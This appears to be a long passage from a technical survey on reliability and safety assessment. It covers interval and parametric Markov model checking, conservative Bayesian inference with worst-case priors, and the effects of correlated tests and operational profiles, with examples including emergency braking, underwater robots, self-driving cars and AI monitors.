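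One remedy is to split the range of the shared rate, run the calculation on each piece, and take the lowest and highest results. Two pieces narrow the range for p(1 − p) to 0.165 to 0.33, and four narrow it to about 0.19 to 0.29. But ten shared rates with four pieces each would need more than a million runs. The survey finds that splitting works well for up to about 15 unknown rates, or when the shared rates have little influence. Even with one unknown rate, splitting can leave much of the range unsettled. On a 33-state model of a computer network, it determined within milliseconds whether the requirement held at 64% of the rate's possible values, but it settled only another 2% in the rest of an hour. An exact method settled at least 99% in 15 seconds.

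Another remedy is to rewrite the chain so that the shared rate appears in fewer places. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) automate this in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, which gives tighter bounds and speeds up some calculations by orders of magnitude.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, show how much information can be lost by using a separate range for each transition probability. One of their test cases is a Mars rover that receives its commands over unreliable satellite channels. The smallest version has 643 different expressions for its transition probabilities, but these contain only six unknown quantities. After 100,000 simulated missions, separate ranges put the probability of success between 0 and 79.7% at 99.9% confidence. Keeping only the values of the six quantities that were consistent with all the ranges at once narrowed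 this to between 48.8% and 51.5%, with the same data and confidence level. The method can also expose a faulty model, because if no values fit all the ranges, either the sample was very unlucky or the assumed links between the transitions are wrong.

### Choosing between ranges and a formula

An exact formula is better when the model has few unknown rates and they appear in many places. The number of states matters less. According to *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, computing the formula for a model with about 300,000 states took around 90 seconds. But the length of the formula can double with each additional unknown rate. The probability that none of n different faults occurs is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out, or more than a million for 20 faults.

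Ranges are preferable when the model is large and has many different unknown rates, when it includes choices, or when nobody can write down a formula. Schnitzer and colleagues' largest rover model has 1.7 million states, and analyzing it with plain ranges took 36 minutes. The formula-based analysis of the TaxiNet aircraft could not get beyond four steps in two hours. The speed of ranges depends on treating the states separately. Suilen and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard in general when probabilities at different states depend on one another, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

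If each unknown rate belongs to only one state, giving each state its own range doesn't loosen the bounds. For the agent whose monitor misses 5% of errors, this method gives the same upper bound of 0.66% as putting the worst end of each interval into the formula.

Newer software extends the method to even larger models. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) built *IntervalMDP.jl*, which runs the updates in parallel on graphics processors. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) estimated separate ranges for each coordinate of a system, such as its position and its speed, and reduced memory use by a factor of up to 23. Using separate ranges is valid only if the coordinates change independently of one another, given the present state and action.

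### From test data to a guarantee for the whole model

The intervals usually come from test data, although an analyst can also derive them from worst-case priors. Suppose the model has m unknown transitions and the analyst wants 95% confidence in the final result. Under the Bonferroni correction, each interval can have at most a 0.05/m chance of missing the true transition probability. If every interval contains the true value, the real system is one of the chains that the model represents, so the true probability of harm lies between the computed limits.

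Even with 1,000 transitions, the correction only raises the upper bound for a transition that never occurred in n trials from about 3/n to 9.9/n. Analysts can make the increase smaller by correcting for fewer transitions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) leaves out transitions whose outcome is certain, and Schnitzer and colleagues pool the data for transitions known to have the same probability.

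Researchers differ on which interval to use for this. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses a corrected version of Wilson's interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson instead, because the argument for the whole model holds only if every interval reaches its stated coverage, though this choice makes the system more cautious.

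Analysts have to divide the allowed probability of error among the model's transitions. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) prints a formula that instead divides the interval's half-width by the number of transitions, which makes the ranges narrower as the model grows. For 100 transitions with 1,000 observations each, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 6.4 percentage points for 95% confidence overall, but the printed formula gives 0.04 percentage points.

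Many programs collect data, compute the limits, and collect more data if the limits are too far apart. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found that most published methods of this kind use the full error allowance again in every round, which invalidates their guarantees. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* replaces ordinary intervals with confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once with a stated probability, so an analyst can stop at any time. Their program needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the best earlier one.

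Transitions that never occurred in testing are a problem for claims with no time limit. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that has only ever landed tails. If heads has any chance, it will eventually come up; otherwise it never will. No finite run of tails can settle which is true, so the probability of ever seeing heads could be 0 or 1. A claim about the next 1,000 tosses doesn't have this problem, because a small upper bound on the chance of heads per toss also limits the chance of seeing heads in 1,000 tosses. Many algorithms avoid the problem by requiring the probability of every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero, which assumes that the analyst already knows which transitions are possible.

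*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) points out that the guarantee also assumes one fixed system generated all the data. If a filter's miss rate varies, testing it gives an interval for the average rate. The rate at a particular visit may lie outside that interval, so the analyst needs a wider range.

### A car that brakes automatically

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, developed a way to widen the ranges and applied it to an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stay more than 5 metres from it. An object detector checks each camera image for the obstacle. When it detects the obstacle, a controller chooses full, light or no braking, depending on the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. When it misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake.

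The model has two parts. One describes the car and its controller, with positions and speeds grouped into cells. The model doesn't specify where in a cell the car is, so several cells may be possible next, and the environment chooses among them. The other part describes the detector, and Cleaveland and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. They count the detections in each bin and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate. With b bins and an overall error allowance of α, each interval gets α/b.
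3. They widen each interval at both ends to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin. To estimate the change, they fit an S-shaped curve to all the data by logistic regression and take the difference between its highest and lowest points in the bin.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the model's lowest and highest values. It assumes that the interval for each bin is widened by at least as much as the detection rate varies within that bin. The average rate in a bin lies between the bin's lowest and highest rates, so extending the interval by the full difference between them is enough to cover both. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their studies, but they leave a theoretical investigation to future work.

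Narrow bins make the intervals from step 2 wider, because each bin contains less data and the error allowance is split among more intervals. Wide bins reduce this problem but need more widening in step 3.

In the first study, Cleaveland and colleagues used a synthetic detector that finds the obstacle from x metres away with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). This is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 95% at 5 metres. In a 5-metre bin centred on 35 metres, the true rate varies from 44% to 56%. Even with unlimited data, the method would give a more cautious range of about 38% to 62%, because it adds the full difference of 12 percentage points on each side of the average.

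The second study used YOLO11, a neural network that detects objects, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The researchers collected 181,000 observations of the detector from 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. They then tested the whole braking system in 500 runs that started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the true collision probability. The researchers compared the results of these runs with the ranges from their method and from three simpler methods.

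| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | Correct at every bin width | Correct at every bin width |
| Intervals without widening | Correct only for very small bins | Correct only for small bins |
| Point estimates of the detection rates | Similar failures, with narrower ranges | Never correct |
| Intervals from the fitted curve alone | Almost the same as using the true rates | Wrong for small bins |

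The fitted curve did well with the synthetic detector because that detector, unlike YOLO11, follows exactly the kind of curve that logistic regression fits. The full method was correct in both studies, but its ranges were very wide for large bins, so a result can be correct in this sense and still be too imprecise to support a safety claim.

The agreement in CARLA is weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears. Each of the 500 approaches produced about 360 images of the same car, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. The Clopper–Pearson calculation treats the images as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow, and the widening may have hidden this problem. Like the TaxiNet model, this one treats errors in successive images as independent, given the distance. If one miss makes another more likely, the detection rate after a miss could fall below the range for that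 bin. An analyst could allow for this by including the detector's last result in the state. The model would then have separate ranges for images that follow a detection and those that follow a miss, and the testers would have about twice as many rates to estimate.

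## Combining tests with prior evidence: conservative Bayesian inference

Almost every interval so far rests on test results alone. Assessors usually also know things like how thoroughly the developers checked the design and how well similar systems have worked in use. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the tests, but it needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible error rate. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a few statements, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 0.0001". It then finds the prior that agrees with those statements and is least favourable to the claim.

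A complete prior is hard to justify because nobody has evidence that detailed. Someone who has reviewed a monitor's design may have good grounds for being 90% sure that its miss rate is below 0.0001, but will have no grounds for saying how much of that 90% belongs between 0.00003 and 0.00004. Analysts usually fill the gap with a convenient distribution, such as the uniform prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that this adds assumptions nobody has argued for. The assumptions do little harm when a test produces many failures, because the data then outweigh the prior. But safety tests tend to produce few failures or none, so the assumptions can decide the result.

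### Deriving the worst prior

Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the error rate is at most ε, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most a larger value b. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem weights the prior probability of each possible rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that rate passes every trial. The updated confidence is the share of the total weighted probability at or below b.

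Zhao and colleagues prove that the prior with the smallest such share puts all its probability at two points. For a test without failures, the reasoning is short:

1. The probability θ has to lie between 0 and ε, where it supports the claim. It supports the claim least at ε, because a system with that rate is the least likely in the range to pass the test.
2. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would also support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above b.
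3. A system with a rate far above b would probably have failed during the test, so clean results nearly rule it out. The worst place for the remaining probability is therefore just above b.

The lowest confidence that agrees with the assessor's belief is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 96%. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1. A system with a rate of 0.0001 is 2.46 times as likely to pass 1,000 trials as one with a rate of 0.001, so the odds rise to about 22 to 1. The table gives the confidence that the rate is at most 0.001 for other starting beliefs and test lengths.

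| Clean trials | 10% sure beforehand | 50% sure beforehand | 90% sure beforehand | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 62% | 94% | 99.3% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 91% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

After 1,000 clean trials, CBI gives a much higher figure than the uniform prior if the assessor was 90% sure beforehand, and a much lower figure if the assessor was 10% sure. CBI is therefore cautious only relative to the assessor's prior beliefs.

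### How much testing a prior belief can save

An assessor who starts 90% sure that the error rate is below 0.0001 needs 830 error-free trials to reach 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001. An assessor who starts 50% sure needs 3,270, and one who starts 10% sure needs 5,710. The ordinary confidence bound requires 2,995 regardless of prior belief.

Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study using ordinary confidence bounds found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. With CBI, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

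The saving in trials disappears as the claimed rate b approaches ε. CBI needs more trials than the ordinary bound if b is less than about 1.3 times ε when θ = 0.9, or less than 58 times ε when θ = 0.5. No amount of testing supports a claim below ε, because all of the prior probability θ could lie between the claimed rate and ε. To make such a claim, an assessor has to justify a prior belief with a lower ε.

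### Each question has its own worst prior

The two-point prior above is the worst one for a question about a bound on the rate. Other questions have different worst priors, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong one gives results that are too optimistic. Suppose that after 1,200 clean trials the assessor with θ = 0.9 wants to know the highest possible chance of a failure on the next trial. The worst prior for that question puts the doubtful 10% at a rate of about 0.00097. If the assessor then used this prior to find the confidence that the rate is at most 0.001, both points would lie below the limit and the answer would be 100%, when the correct worst case is 96.4%.

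Operators often want to know the chance that a system will handle its next m demands without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and assigns a probability to each. Given k demands handled correctly and r failures, the most pessimistic prior consistent with these probabilities places all of each range's probability at a single point.

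If there were no failures, these points crowd towards a rate y\*, which Salako and Muhammad call an attractor. A range below y\* puts its probability at its upper end, a range above y\* at its lower end, and the range that contains y\* at y\* itself. The attractor is the most damaging rate because a system that fails this often could well have passed the tests and could well fail later. It satisfies

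worst-case chance of m correct demands = (1 − y\*)ᵐ(m + k)/k

Since y\* and the worst-case chance depend on each other, the analyst starts with a guess and recalculates each in turn until both values settle. They settled quickly in every case that Salako and Muhammad checked.

Failures add a second special rate, a repeller, below the attractor. In each range below the repeller, the probability now sits at the lower end. A system with a rate near zero would almost never produce the failures that occurred, so probability placed there loses nearly all its weight and can no longer support the claim.

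### What the shape of a prior contributes

Salako and Muhammad used this solution to measure how much a uniform prior assumes. They kept only the probabilities that it gives to rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and a boundary such as 10⁻⁴, and above that boundary. They then calculated how many demands a system must handle before its chance of getting through the next 46 reaches 99.01%. The totals in the table include the demands that failed.

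| Failures | Uniform prior | Worst prior, boundary at 10⁻⁴ | Worst prior, boundary at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 256,362 |

All three priors in each row assign the same probabilities to the chosen ranges. The uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability evenly over rates from 10⁻⁴ to 1, and a few thousand demands without a failure rule out most of those rates. When there are no failures, the worst prior puts the same 99.99% at a rate of about 0.00024, where a system can easily handle thousands of demands without failing. The uniform prior therefore requires only a tenth as much testing as the worst prior, because of its shape within the ranges.

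With the boundary at 10⁻⁴, the first failure doubles the total for the uniform prior but raises the total for the worst prior by only 12%. Each later failure adds about 4,600 demands under the uniform prior and about 24,000 under the worst prior. The ratio settles at a little over five, so caution about the prior still matters after several failures.

A uniform prior is an odd belief about safety software because it gives a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ only a 1 in 10,000 chance. An assessor with better evidence would start from more favourable probabilities and need fewer test demands.

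### When one failure removes all confidence

Suppose the assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is below 0.0001 now sees one failure in the test. That belief is consistent with a rate of exactly zero, so the worst prior now puts the whole 90% there. A system with a rate of zero never fails, so the failure rules out that rate. All the remaining probability lies above 0.001, so confidence in the claim falls to zero and stays there however many clean trials follow.

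To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues require the assessor to be certain that the true rate is at or above some floor. For a car, they suggest 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. The result after a failure depends on the floor. In the example, an assessor with a floor of 10⁻⁶ needs 7,660 trials, including the failure, to reach 95% confidence, compared with 830 if none had failed. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, the total is about 14,600. If a death occurred after the self-driving car had driven 69 million clean miles, the car would need to drive about 1.5 billion more without another.

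The same difficulty arises in predicting the next m demands. Salako and Muhammad show that after any failure, the worst-case chance of no further failures in those demands is zero unless the assessor has divided the rates into at least three ranges. In effect, the evidence must suggest that the system is very reliable but not perfect. Even then, the chance cannot exceed (1 − y₂)ᵐ, where y₂ is the upper end of the second range. For the chance to reach 99.01% over 46 demands after a failure, y₂ must be below about 0.00022.

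Salako and Muhammad defend a result of zero against the complaint that it is too cautious, arguing that the assessor's evidence was too weak to exclude a very unfavourable explanation of the failure. Their view is consistent, but it means that a single statement such as "90% sure that the rate is below 0.0001" is not enough for a test that might produce a failure. The assessor should also fix the floor before the test, because a floor chosen afterwards could be set to give the desired result.

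### A new version of a tested system

Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to systems that change after testing. They add a second belief, held with confidence φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. If θ and φ add up to 1 or less, the two beliefs might never be true together, and the worst-case confidence in the new version is zero.

Suppose the old version of the self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further testing to support the same safety claim as the old one. If the assessor is only 99% sure that it is no worse, the new version must itself drive about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it must drive more than 170 million. That is more than the 69 million miles a car would need if it were assessed from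 scratch with the original 90% belief, because the assessor no longer holds that belief directly about the new version.

More evidence about the old version can count against the new one. The worst prior includes the possibility that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is not. A very long clean record makes this possibility more likely, so beyond some point, each extra mile driven by the old version increases the number of miles the new version must drive.

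### Failure records that leave out the type of error

A monitor can fail by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false positive) or by missing a real danger (a false negative). Many records show that a failure occurred but not which kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines whether an assessor can use such a record safely.

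The two types of error have separate unknown rates, and the claim is about their sum. The assessor has some prior confidence that this sum meets an engineering target, and also sets a floor for either the sum or each rate. Four theorems give the lowest confidence in the claim for each combination of test record and floor. The last column of the table applies them to the running example, with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and one failure.

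| Theorem | Record shows the type of failure | Floor | Trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10⁻⁶ for the sum | 7,660 |
| 2 | No | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each type | 7,660 |
| 3 | Yes | 10⁻⁶ for the sum | No number is enough |
| 4 | Yes | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each type | About 9,270 |

Theorem 3 gives zero confidence for the same reason as before. A floor on the sum still allows one type of error to be impossible. If the failure was a false positive, then under the worst prior a system that meets the target never produces false positives, so the failure proves that this system doesn't meet it. Setting a separate floor for each type of error rules out this prior.

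The theorems can differ much more than they do in this example. In a scenario with an error target of about 10⁻¹⁰, a monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion correct classifications. Under Theorem 4, the monitor then needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to restore the assessor's confidence, around a thousand times as many as under Theorems 1 and 2. When there have been no failures, all four theorems give the same result, even with a coarse record.

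Knowing less can lead to more confidence here because the prior that is worst for a false positive is not the worst for a false negative. For any single prior, the confidence based on the coarse record is an average of the confidence after each type of failure, and no single prior makes both as low as they can be. The coarse figure is still the correct worst case for somebody who knows only the number of failures, but an assessor who later learns the type may have to withdraw the claim, whichever type it was.

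Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every way of dividing the failures between the two types and using the lowest result. Two failures require three calculations, one each for two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each type. Recording the type of each failure would be better but can be difficult. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, somebody has to work out whether the car would have hit anything to determine whether the alarm was false.

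### Belief that a system has no faults

A formal proof or a very simple design can support a different kind of belief, that the system has no faults and its failure rate is exactly zero. Clean trials never reduce the probability placed at zero, and that probability supports claims about long periods of use. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no faults and makes no assumption about its failure rate if it does. After 1,000 clean demands, the chance that it handles the next 1,000 is at least 97.4%, compared with 50% under a uniform prior.

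The guaranteed chance of no failures over an unlimited number of future demands stays at 90%, however long the test. The worst-case prior puts the other 10% of the probability on a failure rate so low that the test could not have revealed it, although the system would fail eventually. A single failure proves that the system has faults, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

This kind of belief suits small conventional components. Zhao and colleagues suggest using it for the simple subsystem that brings a self-driving car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by established methods even if the rest of the car runs on machine learning. The belief is much harder to defend for a neural network. Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier's error rate is above zero, citing a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which errors persisted.

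Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a substitute for fault-freeness. They divide a network's error rate into three parts:

- the Bayes error, which no classifier could avoid, for instance because people label the same image differently
- the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the chosen network design
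- the estimation error, which is the gap between the trained network and the best one possible with that design

Developers could in principle reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero, so a "possibly perfect" network is one whose error rate equals the Bayes error. The assessor can assign some prior probability to the network having that error rate. As support, the framework cites research showing that training can find the best possible solution, but "best" there means the best fit to the training data. A network can fit that data perfectly and still make avoidable errors in use.

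### Turning verification of a network into a prior belief

The same framework shows how an assessor might get θ and ε from formal verification. Verification software can prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a certain distance of a given example. If the network is right about each example, and the right answer doesn't change within these distances, the network is right throughout the verified regions. Its error rate is then at most the share of future inputs that fall outside those regions, and that share becomes ε. The assessor's doubt about the two conditions and the verification software becomes 1 − θ.

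The illustration uses inputs spread evenly along a line, where a modest number of regions can cover nearly everything. An image has thousands of dimensions, and small regions around the test images would cover almost none of the images a camera might record. The resulting ε would be too close to 1 to be useful. Zhao and colleagues list turning development work into a numerical belief as an open challenge, and they expect it to need expert judgement and records of similar networks.

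*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also avoids relying on a single prior. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's settings, and the method reports how far the result varies across them. It groups a language model's tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, and the method weights these estimates by the operational profile to calculate overall reliability. The method applies only if every task starts in a new session without memory, so it doesn't cover agents that work through many connected steps.

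### Using the results in a Markov model

The result of CBI can be used as a range in interval model checking. The Bonferroni correction still works for several such ranges, provided that the assessor's beliefs about the transitions were independent before the tests. Otherwise, clean test results for one component could reduce confidence in another, as can happen with two versions of a car.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, combined CBI with parametric model checking for an underwater robot that searches for a panel and turns a valve. Muddy water can put the robot in a low-visibility state, from which each step carries a small probability x of a catastrophic failure. Nobody had observed such a failure, so they used CBI for x. If the assessor is θ sure that a catastrophic failure from this state is impossible, the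 expected value of x after n clean steps is at most

[(1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1))] × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ = 0.9, this is about 0.041/n. After 49 simulated missions, the bound was 0.000032, roughly three times the true value of 0.00001 that Zhao and colleagues had set in the simulation.

The robot's other transitions occurred often enough to provide useful counts, and the researchers used sets of priors for these. Each prior has a best guess for the probability and a strength, expressed as a number of imaginary trials. The updated estimate is the average of the guess and the observed share, weighted by the numbers of imaginary and real trials. Suppose the guess may be anywhere from 0.1% to 1% and the strength anywhere from 100 to 300 trials. If the event occurs in 5 of 1,000 real trials, the updated estimate lies between 0.41% and 0.62%. If it occurs in 30 (3%, well outside the range of guesses),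 the estimate lies between 2.3% and 2.8%. The second range is more than twice as wide, so the analyst can see that the data conflict with the priors.

Putting these values into the formulas for the whole mission gave a probability of success between 85.7% and 96.1%, and a probability of catastrophic failure between 0.080% and 0.155%. The robot can update these figures during a mission. If it stays in one state longer than expected because its sensors have missed the mud, several ranges widen together, and the robot can abort the mission.

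These mission ranges are narrower than confidence intervals would be, because they cover only disagreement about the prior, not chance variation in the counts. For 5 occurrences in 1,000 trials, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, about five times as wide as the range from the set of priors. The lower figure for catastrophic failure is not a best case, because both ends of the range use the same pessimistic value of x from CBI. An analyst who needs an upper bound for a safety case should use a bound, rather than an expected value, for every transition.

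All these results assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

### Does the prior decide the answer?

Critics can fairly object that the result depends mostly on the assessor's prior belief. In the running example, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the required test from 3,270 trials to 830. An assessor who starts 95% sure that the rate is below 0.0001 needs no test to claim 95% confidence that it is below 0.001. Salako and Muhammad concede in their 2025 paper that, for the highest reliability requirements, the prior statements will strongly influence the result. Gerasimou and Zhao make a similar point about Markov models, where inaccurate priors can produce incorrect verification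 results and lead engineers to poor design decisions.

Defenders of CBI reply that a complete prior influences the result just as much and is harder to examine. A reviewer can ask for the evidence behind "90% sure that the rate is below 0.0001", but can hardly question every point on a curve. In the study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues add that CBI is useful even when it fails to support a claim, because it shows which evidence is missing. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for questioning experts, which American nuclear risk assessors have used where they lacked data. If several values of θ remain defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation for each.

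This reply answers the charge that CBI hides its assumptions, but it doesn't provide the evidence for θ. That evidence could come from the record of similar systems. Eight successes out of eight justify 90% confidence in the ninth, by the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods. But showing with 95% confidence that one earlier system had a rate below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 clean trials, so eight systems need about 240,000. Years of ordinary use may supply that many for a braking system. A new kind of AI monitor has no such history, and running the full 2,995 trials would be less work for its developers than justifying the belief that reduces them to 830.

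An assessor can also work backwards and report how strong the prior belief would have to be. To reach 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, someone who has seen 1,000 clean trials must have been at least 88% sure beforehand that it was below 0.0001. After 3,000 clean trials the figure is 56%, and after 5,000 it is 17%. A regulator can then decide whether the evidence supports that much belief without accepting the developer's value of θ.

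## Adding doubt about the tests and the model

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. That bound accounts only for chance in which cases the testers drew. The true rate could be well above it if failures come in bursts that the test missed, if the test cases were easier than real ones, or if the grader overlooked failures. The argument that links the test result to a safety claim may also contain a mistake. More trials of the same kind do little to remove these doubts, so the assessor has to look for each one and estimate how much it weakens the safety claim.

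### When one trial affects the next

Failures can cluster for several reasons. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a failure may corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely, or conditions may grow steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Failures can also cluster when the same task is run repeatedly.

Salako and Zhao describe such dependence with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. For the failure rate to stay at x on every trial, the probability of a failure after a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of n trials without a failure is then

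(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. The correlation between neighbouring trials is (λ − x)/(1 − x). The table shows how often a system with a failure rate of 1% would pass 300 trials.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Correlation | Chance of passing all 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 6.5% |
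| 50% | 0.49 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 73% |
| 100% | 1 | 99% |

A slight correlation of known size does little harm. Even when half of all failures are immediately followed by another (λ = 0.5), running 591 trials instead of 299 brings the chance of passing back to 5%. But assessors rarely know λ, and they can't estimate it from a test without failures.

Salako and Zhao therefore treat λ as uncertain. The assessor states a probability that the trials are positively correlated, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the worst prior consistent with that probability. The assessor in the table is 90% sure beforehand that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 and wants to claim that it is at most 0.001. The table gives the lowest justified confidence in that claim.

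| Clean trials | Independence certain | 1% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 97% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 82% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

As failure-free trials accumulate, confidence peaks at about 98% and then falls sharply. Under the worst prior, a good system fails at a rate of exactly 0.0001, so it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A system with a failure rate just above 0.001 and perfectly correlated trials has a 99.9% chance of completing any number of trials without a failure. A longer clean record is therefore stronger evidence for the correlated system.

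The collapse doesn't depend on the extreme shape of this prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* reports the same rise and fall for three complete priors when the assessor gave a 5% probability to positive correlation and another 5% to negative correlation. Negative correlation made no visible difference.

Even a very small doubt about whether test results are independent can matter in a long test. In Salako and Zhao's example of 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is certain the results are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.000047. With a prior probability of only 0.35% that the results are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. The bound jumps because the clean record raises the probability of positive correlation from 0.35% to more than 1%,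 which makes 99% confidence in any low failure rate impossible.

Two kinds of evidence prevent the collapse. If the system may have no faults, a long clean record also supports that possibility. An assessor who starts out 90% sure the system has no faults, with the same 1% doubt about correlation, ends up with about 99% confidence. A few failures can also help, because a system with perfectly correlated trials would fail either every time or never. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only with far more testing. Testers can also use the failures to check for clustering, by comparing the failure rate just after a failure with the overall rate.

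It is easier to design the tests so that the dependence doesn't arise. Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption when the system and its surroundings return to the same starting state between demands. For an AI agent, that would mean a new session, empty memory and a restored environment for every run. The Klotz model assumes the same dependence between every pair of neighbouring trials, so it can't represent a software update or a season of bad weather.

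### When the test differs from use

Salako and Zhao mention a more ordinary explanation for a long clean record, that the test inputs were easy. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's error rate as the total probability, under the operational profile, of the inputs it gets wrong. The same classifier can therefore have different error rates for different populations of users.

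Nobody can list every input with its probability, so analysts divide the inputs into groups, or strata. If stratum i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and has an error rate pᵢ, the overall rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends this reweighting when test cases already exist but don't follow the profile. Suppose the filter's test had 800 hazardous inputs in English, of which it missed 1, and 200 in other languages, of which it missed 2. If half of the hazardous inputs in use are in other languages, the estimated miss rate is 0.5 × 1/800 + 0.5 × 2/200, or 0.56%, compared with 0.3% before reweighting. If the reviewer misses 1% of hazardous inputs, independently of the filter, the chance of a joint miss in the year rises from 26% to 43%.

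Reweighting also widens the interval, because half of the weight now rests on 200 inputs. The upper bounds for the two strata are 0.69% and 3.6%, each at 97.5% confidence. Together they give an overall upper bound of 2.1% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.77% from the unweighted test.

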